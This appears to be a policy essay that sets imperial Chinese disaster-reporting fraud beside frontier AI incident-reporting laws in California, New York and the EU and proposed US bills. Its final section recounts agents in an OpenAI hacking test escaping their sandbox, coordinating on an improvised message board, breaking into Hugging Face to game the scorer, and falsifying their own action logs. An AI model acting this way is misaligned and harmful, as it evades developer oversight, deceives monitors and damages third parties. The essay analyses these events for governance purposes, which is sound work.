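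Ban Gu wrote this history under the restored Han dynasty, which had good reason to make Wang Mang look ridiculous. Still, Ban Gu's account of what happened next is believable. So many people forged omens to win titles that those who had not teased each other about lacking a letter of appointment from Heaven. Wang Mang accepted the forgeries that had put him on the throne, but he eventually had an official investigate, and imprisoned people whose omens were not on the approved list.

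Officials sometimes changed the date of a good omen. The five visible planets gathered in one part of the sky in May 205 BCE, but the official history moved the event back to the tenth month, in 206 BCE, to coincide with the founding of the Han. Pankenier notes that Gao Yun, a fifth-century CE scholar, mocked the new date because the sun was in a quite different part of the sky that month. Venus and Mercury never stray far from the sun, so the planets could not have gathered there at that time.

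### The rain of 754

In the autumn of 754, under the Tang dynasty, rain fell on the capital region for more than sixty days, and Emperor Xuanzong worried about the crops. According to the *Comprehensive Mirror*, an eleventh-century chronicle by Sima Guang, the chief minister, Yang Guozhong, picked out some healthy ears of grain, showed them to the emperor and convinced him that the rain, though heavy, had not harmed the harvest.

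The ears of grain were presumably real, but Yang Guozhong had chosen which ones to show Xuanzong. The deception was hard to detect from inside the palace, where the emperor could see the rain but not the fields.

When Fang Guan, the governor of Fufeng, reported floods in his district, Yang Guozhong sent a censor to investigate him. Censors' job was to expose misconduct, including that of ministers. After this, the chronicle says, nobody in the empire dared to report a disaster that year. Yang Guozhong was willing to admit to a disaster when he could blame a rival for it. He had blamed the region's bad weather on the governor of the capital, who had refused to join his faction, and had him demoted.

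The emperor had doubts and told Gao Lishi, his most trusted eunuch, to speak frankly about the endless rain. Gao replied that since the emperor had handed his authority to the chief minister, Yang Guozhong, rewards and punishments had followed no rule and yin and yang were out of order. He asked how he could dare to speak. The emperor said nothing and did not act on what he had heard. A rebellion broke out at the end of the following year, and in 756 mutinous soldiers killed Yang as the court fled the capital.

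### The droughts of Gansu

Officials in Gansu, a poor, dry province in the north-west, had the opposite motive under the Qing dynasty. In 1774 the Qianlong emperor allowed the province to sell a scholarly degree for grain to stock its granaries against famine. The provincial treasurer, Wang Danwang, had the counties collect silver instead, and he and his colleagues kept much of it.

That left them with a great deal of grain that existed only on paper. They explained its absence by reporting a drought every year and claiming to have distributed the grain to the hungry. Almost everyone in the province who might have objected was taking a share. In 1777 the emperor sent two senior officials to inspect the granaries, and local officials deceived them into reporting that the grain was there.

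The emperor discovered the fraud by accident in 1781, after he sent his ministers Heshen and Agui to deal with a Muslim revolt in Gansu. Both reported rain, and Agui complained that heavy rain was holding up the army. The emperor wondered why a province whose officials had reported drought year after year was suddenly so wet. He ordered an inquiry that led to the execution of more than fifty officials, including Wang Danwang.

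Agui was explaining a military delay. He had no stake in the relief accounts and no reason to misreport the weather. His remark gave the emperor a reason to investigate, although one rainy summer did not rule out six earlier dry ones. The missing grain provided the remaining evidence.

Officials in Gansu invented disasters because they could profit from the relief funds. Under most licensing schemes, a frontier AI developer would gain nothing similar by reporting an incident, so it is more likely to conceal real incidents than to invent false ones.

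### The harvest of 1958

The worst case came during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. Local officials competed to announce impossibly large harvests. The government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, then cut the figure to 250 million the next year and later to 200 million.

The state based its share of the grain on what it believed the countryside had grown. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took more grain than in 1958. When villages could not deliver, many officials accused the peasants of hiding food. Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million.

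In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen examined why some provinces behaved so much more recklessly than others by comparing those led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members. Alternates had much to gain from promotion, since full membership brought far more power and privilege, while most full members had little prospect of rising higher. The excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher in provinces led by alternates. Kung and Chen estimate that the leader's rank alone explains about 17% of the excess death rate.

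The study is indirect evidence of false reporting because it measured how much grain the provinces took, not how much they lied about. An ambitious leader could have seized too much grain while knowing the true harvest. But the result fits the rest of this account, in which officials' careers depended on good figures and other people went hungry as a result.

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao circulated the letter and dismissed him, and the pressure for high figures resumed.

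### What the throne tried

Imperial governments knew that officials lied about disasters. The Tang Code, which was in force in 754, prescribed seventy blows for an official who failed to report a drought, flood, frost, hailstorm or plague of insects, or who reported one falsely. The rule was sensible, but Yang Guozhong could decide whom the government punished.

*Bureaucracy and Famine in Eighteenth-Century China*, Pierre-Étienne Will's standard study, describes the far more elaborate Qing system. Local officials had to report summer disasters by the end of the sixth lunar month and autumn ones by the end of the ninth. Late officials lost salary at first, then rank, and finally their posts. This discouraged delay, but it gave an official who was already months late a new reason not to report the disaster at all.

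After the first report, normally within about forty days, the magistrate and officials from outside the county surveyed the fields and estimated how many tenths of the crop each area had lost. From 1738 a loss of five tenths reduced the land tax by 10%, and a total loss reduced it by 70%. Losses below five tenths usually brought no reduction, so a small change in an estimate could matter a great deal to a village, and a clerk could charge for making it.

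Surveyors could also be in danger. In 1808 Li Yuchang, a young official, went to check flood relief in Shanyang county in Jiangsu and found that the magistrate, Wang Shenhan, had padded the lists of recipients. Wang tried to bribe him. When that failed, Wang had Li's servants poison and hang him, and the prefect accepted the death as suicide. The murder was discovered because Li's uncle found blood on Li's clothes and appealed to the capital. The emperor had the magistrate and the prefect executed.

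The Qing emperors also set up a way for officials to report to them without going through the bureaucracy. Under the Kangxi emperor, selected officials began to send secret palace memorials, which they wrote themselves and sent in locked boxes for the emperor alone to open. He wrote his comments in red and returned them. This kept the reports away from the officials who handled ordinary memorials, who could warn a colleague or suppress a complaint. The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, extended the privilege to more than a thousand people, so a governor could never be sure what his subordinates were writing about him.

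The court could check claims of disaster against separate reports on rainfall and grain prices. Magistrates measured how deep the rain had soaked into the soil, and provinces reported grain prices every month. A county's claim of ruinous drought was suspect if its soil was wet and its grain cheap. But most of these figures came from the same magistrates who reported the disasters. In Gansu the governor-general, the treasurer and many of the magistrates were all part of the fraud, so extra reports from inside the province repeated the same false claims to the emperor. The price reports also became less reliable in the nineteenth century, when some places sent the same figures month after month.

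A much older remedy was to have someone else watch the same event. In 193 CE the Han court expected an eclipse. Morgan translates an account in which the chief astronomer, Wang Li, announced at about five past two in the afternoon that the time had passed and nothing had happened. The court congratulated the emperor. But he had secretly told an official in his secretariat to keep watching, and at about a quarter to four an eclipse began that eventually covered nearly half the sun.

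Jia Xu, a senior official, wanted the emperor to punish Wang Li and the minister responsible for him. The emperor refused, saying that the ways of Heaven were obscure, that anyone could make a mistake, and that blaming the astronomers would only add to his own lack of virtue. He withdrew from the main hall, suspended business for five days and later declared an amnesty.

He was probably right to treat it as a mistake, since anyone who looked up could have seen the eclipse. Ouyang suggests that later astronomers avoided Wang Li's embarrassment by preferring to predict too many eclipses rather than too few, because when one failed to appear, the court could congratulate the emperor on having moved Heaven by his virtue.

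## What frontier developers must report, and who can stop them

The Qing government set deadlines for magistrates to report failed harvests and cut the salaries of those who were late. Since January 2026, California has set reporting deadlines for companies that train frontier AI models, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws with a similar aim. The state laws require only disclosure. The US federal government has no such law, but in 2026 it began to decide in practice when some companies could release their models.

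### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It places extra duties on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

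- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

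A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes of harm, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights but hasn't yet hurt anyone with them, the first kind doesn't apply. If a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers shut it down before it does harm, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the company as the fourth kind describes. The law therefore doesn't cover most near misses, and it didn't cover a breach involving OpenAI in July 2026. A regulator in California will often hear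 of a problem only after someone has been hurt, whereas Dong Zhongshu described Heaven as sending warnings before the ruin.

The reporting section of the law, as Counsel Stack publishes it, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A report to the Office need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The Office must review developers' reports. Members of the public can also send reports, which the Office may choose not to review.

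Both deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report. The law pushes developers to report the incidents they discover, but it does much less to ensure that they detect incidents.

Large developers also have to report on the models they use internally. According to Cal OES's guide to the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, they must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The duty applies even when nothing has gone wrong and covers models that nobody outside the company has seen, but the company itself carries out the assessment and writes the summary.

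If a large developer fails to report, the state's Attorney General can sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The same cap applies when a large developer breaks the safety framework that the law makes it publish. The company writes that framework itself, so it partly chooses the conditions it has to meet under this part of the law.

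The reports are confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027 the Office must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises the information. Confidentiality gives companies one less reason to hide an incident, since those that report need not fear headlines. But a customer or rival who knows about an incident can't check whether the company reported it.

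*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains why a legislature would require reports from developers without giving anyone the power to stop them. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 trusts companies to manage their risks and lets the government check what they say, which is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The paper adds that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The approach is reasonable if the first serious incidents are survivable and someone reports them.

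### New York, Illinois and a wider definition

Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer must tell the state about an incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, of determining that it occurred. The state is setting up an office for this in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a third, broadly similar law. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the three states cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million.

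Congress may replace some of these rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed feature is a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could cover all three frontier laws.

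The draft's definitions were in some ways better than those in the state laws it threatened to displace. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, so it could have covered near misses. The draft also dropped the requirement that the deaths or damage in a catastrophic risk come from a single incident. Under the state laws, a model that contributed to sixty deaths in sixty separate events might never meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which is the only kind of incident California counts without requiring any harm. A regulator would want reports of deception too, since a model that has learned to evade monitoring makes every other report from that company less reliable.

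### The European duties

The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

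A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to make a first report if its model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The first report needs little detail. The developer must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages suits incidents better than a single deadline, because a company often knows that something has gone wrong well before it knows why.

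The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
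|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | State office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
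| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in Europe, but the Commission can act against the model afterwards. In this respect the European system is closer to the Mandate of Heaven than an ordinary licence is, because a ruler held the mandate without applying for it, until Heaven took it away.

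The system works only if companies report incidents, and they do not always do so. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses two incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software written in the Ruby language, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute thinks uncertainty about what companies must report may be partly to blame. If a model breaks into a computer system and nobody dies, a lawyer can argue that none of the listed harms occurred. The Institute recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger reasons to report voluntarily.

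Elsewhere such duties are rare. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined public information about 24 countries through August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries did better at setting up institutions than at verification.

### Approval without a statute

In the weeks after President Trump issued an executive order on vetting frontier models in June 2026, the government showed how much power it already had. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration had taken the unprecedented step of using export controls against Anthropic. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Officially, OpenAI agreed voluntarily. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given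 OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this formalised government approval of public releases, and that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic.

The Center is a critic of the administration and can't know what OpenAI's executives were thinking. But OpenAI held back a product at the government's request and launched it broadly when the government agreed, which is hard to describe as anything except government approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, likewise say that a new licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

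Unlike an ordinary licence, this arrangement has no statute that sets the test GPT-5.6 had to pass, gives the government a deadline to answer, or provides for an appeal. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence so broadly that an informal green light might count as one, which would give the company procedural rights. But a developer that wants a quick answer about its next model has little reason to sue over the last one. Like officials looking for the fault behind an omen, companies have to infer what the government wants from how it has treated others.

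The other part of federal practice is an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration's AI task force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees it. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The news site Semafor calls the accord nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

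By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that board reviews and control standards follow in January. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the date for both, and adds that the parties have not yet fully defined the "key areas" the new controls will monitor. The auditors, whom the companies will choose themselves, could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

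Companies may also have a federal duty to report incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a requirement, dated 9 October, that all AI companies report security incidents to the government and fix them. According to the summary, the requirement followed the discovery that an Anthropic model had entered government networks without authorisation, and the penalties remain unclear. The summary appears to be machine-written and rests on two sources, so it is weak evidence that a binding rule exists.

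Federal practice therefore works as an approval system at release, at least for the one model whose story is public. It is much less like a conditional licence, because the accord's published deadlines do not make a company's right to keep developing models depend on how many incidents it has or how honestly it reports them.

### Three bills

Three proposals in Congress would give federal power a legal basis. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the June draft.

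The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence in the usual sense. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations, not government staff, would examine the model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 3 December as the centre of an AI safety package, described as major in his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them at every such company. He drew a comparison with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

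Since MONITOR's approval comes at release, a company could presumably train a model and use it internally before getting approval. Smith's warning about licences that cover only release applies here, because an unreleased model can still be stolen or escape.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version, set out in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), required developers to report critical safety incidents to an Under Secretary of Commerce. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce the law. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report thirty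 days late could cost a developer $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

FRONTIER's most unusual feature is that the Under Secretary would license the independent verification organisations that inspect developers, and could take a licence away. Developers would only have to let these organisations monitor them, so in imperial terms the conditional mandate belongs to the astronomers rather than the emperor. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the plan, explains that the organisations would monitor risk continuously and report at least twice a year. If one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

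Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that competition would keep the verifiers good, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might also prefer a verifier that finds few problems, and competition would reward that too. Threatening to revoke a verifier's licence for shoddy work helps only if the government can recognise shoddy work, which is why the Foundation also wants the government to have its own strong testing abilities.

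Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although she says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In the fuller draft that Hashim and colleagues reviewed, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when a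 model took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

The draft would also let the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These powers are the closest any of the three proposals comes to a condition on development itself, since a company could comply with every release rule and still be in breach because of how it was building its next model.

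Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. It also has only one Republican backer and is far from a majority. Separate talks in the Senate might produce something different. Stan reported in September that negotiators wanted a general duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a power to block releases, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court.

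In all three bills, the decision to block a model seems to depend mainly on evaluations. The same regulator would also receive incident reports, but as described by their sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues, none of the bills specifies how many incidents, or which ones, would make a developer lose its permission.

The companies have published or circulated plans of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework with outside assessment of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan relies on liability for severe harms to give its other requirements consequences, but states that liability only as a single principle. Anthropic's proposal became public in October, when Politico published a leaked draft bill. Hashim (2026), a critic who plainly wants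 stronger regulation, argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already is.

### The dispute over licensing

The case for licensing begins with irreversible harms. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants the government to decide whether a frontier model is safe before its public release, as it already does for other products that affect health and safety. Sexton concedes that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe such as a biological attack, but says that the capabilities to cause one, especially through hacking, already exist. The idea has had support from both parties. A 2025 bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have barred developers from deploying their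 most powerful models until they had submitted them for federal testing (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

Supporters also doubt that disclosure is enough. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose. The groups ask for mandatory government standards, which are less than a licence but need much of the same machinery. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that private inspectors could eventually do most of the checking, provided the government keeps the authority to act when they fail.

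The size of the fines supports this side. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $50 million by launching a model two weeks early, and the most it can lose by hiding an incident until after the launch is $1 million. A fine that small would do little to deter the company. The threat of losing permission to operate would be a far stronger deterrent, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to hide the incident permanently.

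Opponents reply that nobody yet knows what to require. AEI's John Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and that "freezing" rules in place won't work. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece argues that the government should not simply run the safety tests itself because adequate tests do not exist.

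The best argument against licensing is probably that, if no test separates a safe model from a dangerous one, a regulator with the power to refuse will either approve nearly everything or refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety. A Han emperor who had to act on a comet was in the same position. But the argument also counts against FRONTIER, which Freedman and the opinion piece support, because licensing a private verifier does not give it better tests. It counts at least as strongly against the existing system of informal approval, where the government can refuse without saying what it measured. An opponent of licensing who accepts that the informal system will continue therefore has some reason to prefer a statute with published standards and a right of appeal.

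Delay is a more practical worry. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's plan would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Under a licensing law, a staff shortage would delay every launch, including those of models that fix faults in earlier ones. The legislature could make approval automatic after a deadline, but then an overworked agency would approve models it had not examined. The Institute also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team might manage, and might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

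The small number of companies complicates the complaint that regulation would entrench incumbents. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would protect a cartel of government-approved suppliers from new competitors. Smith partly shares this concern. High thresholds for computing power and revenue would spare most start-ups, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for an application. A challenger would still have to go through a process that the existing companies had helped to design, and rivals' former employees might judge its application. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, an industry group, warns that compulsory audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets.

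In *Regulating AI Development*, written for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can and already do regulate the domestic use of AI, but that regulating the development of ever more capable systems is much harder. Calls for regulation tend to conflate the two. Development takes place at a global frontier, where Koonin argues that the usual methods are much less effective. An American licence would not bind a laboratory in China. Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight would extend the licence's reach, but only while the licensing countries control the supply of those chips.

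## The July 2026 OpenAI breach that the reporting law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's reporting law, SB 53, had been in force for six months, but the state office that receives incident reports later said the attack fell below the law's threshold. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

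### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It had put each agent (a copy of a model that works on a task on its own) in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet.

Many agents got stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in an internal service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. They then looked for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, thinking Hugging Face might have them. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get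 past.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in. A few refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

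Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The agents took credentials and some private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets its users download.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
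| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
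| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 10 August | A state official testifies that the event fell below SB 53's threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* differs from the companies' own accounts on two points. It repeats Bloomberg's count of three models, but OpenAI's technical report names two, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. A third model, also unreleased, attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which may explain the higher count. KQED also says the 17,000 actions took place within hours, but Hugging Face wrote that the intruders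 moved through its systems over a weekend and that the analysis afterwards took hours.

Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But on 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, and the technical report likewise says that the investigation began with an internal alert. Even by OpenAI's version, the company took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company, which had already stopped them.

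### SB 53's four categories

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the law to report the attack. They work on AI policy at the Institute for Law & AI.

Three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and none of them applied. Nobody was injured, so the attack could not count as a breach of a model's weights, regardless of what the agents reached inside OpenAI. For the same reason, it could not count as a loss of control, although in ordinary language it was one. Hugging Face had to rebuild some servers and replace its credentials, which falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

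That leaves deception, which a developer must report even if it causes no harm. Arnold and Llerena found reason for doubt about each part of the definition.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every means available to finish their tasks. In July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but the August investigation largely answered this. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries. All the falsification was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. This gives a lawyer only a weak argument that the agents were cheating on a test and not evading OpenAI's monitoring,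 because a false log misleads anyone who relies on it, including the staff who investigate an alert.

The exception for tests is narrower than some coverage suggested. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed the test to produce hacking against specified targets in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the law's wording, because the law exempts a test only if its purpose is to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself.

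The condition they thought hardest to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack did little damage and injured nobody, and nearly every improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk. But SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes of a catastrophe, and OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The law sets no baseline for judging whether the risk is higher. If the baseline is how high people thought the risk was before July, OpenAI's description comes close to showing that the condition was met.

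### The state's answer

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

That is a reasonable principle, because an office that receives reports of every minor security problem may overlook the serious ones. But a threshold that excludes an attack by hundreds of uncontrolled agents on another company is too high to give much warning.

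Snow also testified sixteen days before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports. If his office was relying on public information, it reached its view before it could have known about the falsified records. Arnold and Llerena anticipated this problem. A developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has risen, before it knows whether to file a report. Answering those questions takes an investigation, but the reports are supposed to help the government decide what to investigate.

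A report would not have told the state much anyway, since OpenAI's first public statement already went further than SB 53 requires.

The gap is wider for events that stay inside a laboratory. In May, agents reached the internet without permission during training. By early July, they had taken control of an internal service and disabled it. These events were the best warnings anyone had of the attack on Hugging Face, but because they hurt nobody, they could have counted under the law only as deception. The summaries of internal risk that large developers must send the state may not fill this gap. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum standard, a company has an incentive to do the assessment badly or skip it.

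They would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even without harm, and extend the duty to events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a failure of safety measures. An agency could adjust the list as it learned more. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and a full report after dealing with the emergency, or cover less urgent events in periodic reports. The laws in New York and Illinois have the same gap.

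### Where the facts came from

Hugging Face established that there had been an attack and its rough scale. It reported the breach to the police and published its account within days. It first tried to analyse the intruders' log with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, so it had to use an openly available model on its own machines. Fortune (2026) describes a fuller, 23-page report that Hugging Face released at the end of July with contributions from OpenAI.

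OpenAI disclosed why the agents attacked and what it had missed beforehand, neither of which Hugging Face could have discovered. OpenAI's own reports contained the embarrassing facts that a team had seen warning signs in late May and that staff let the test continue on 27 June.

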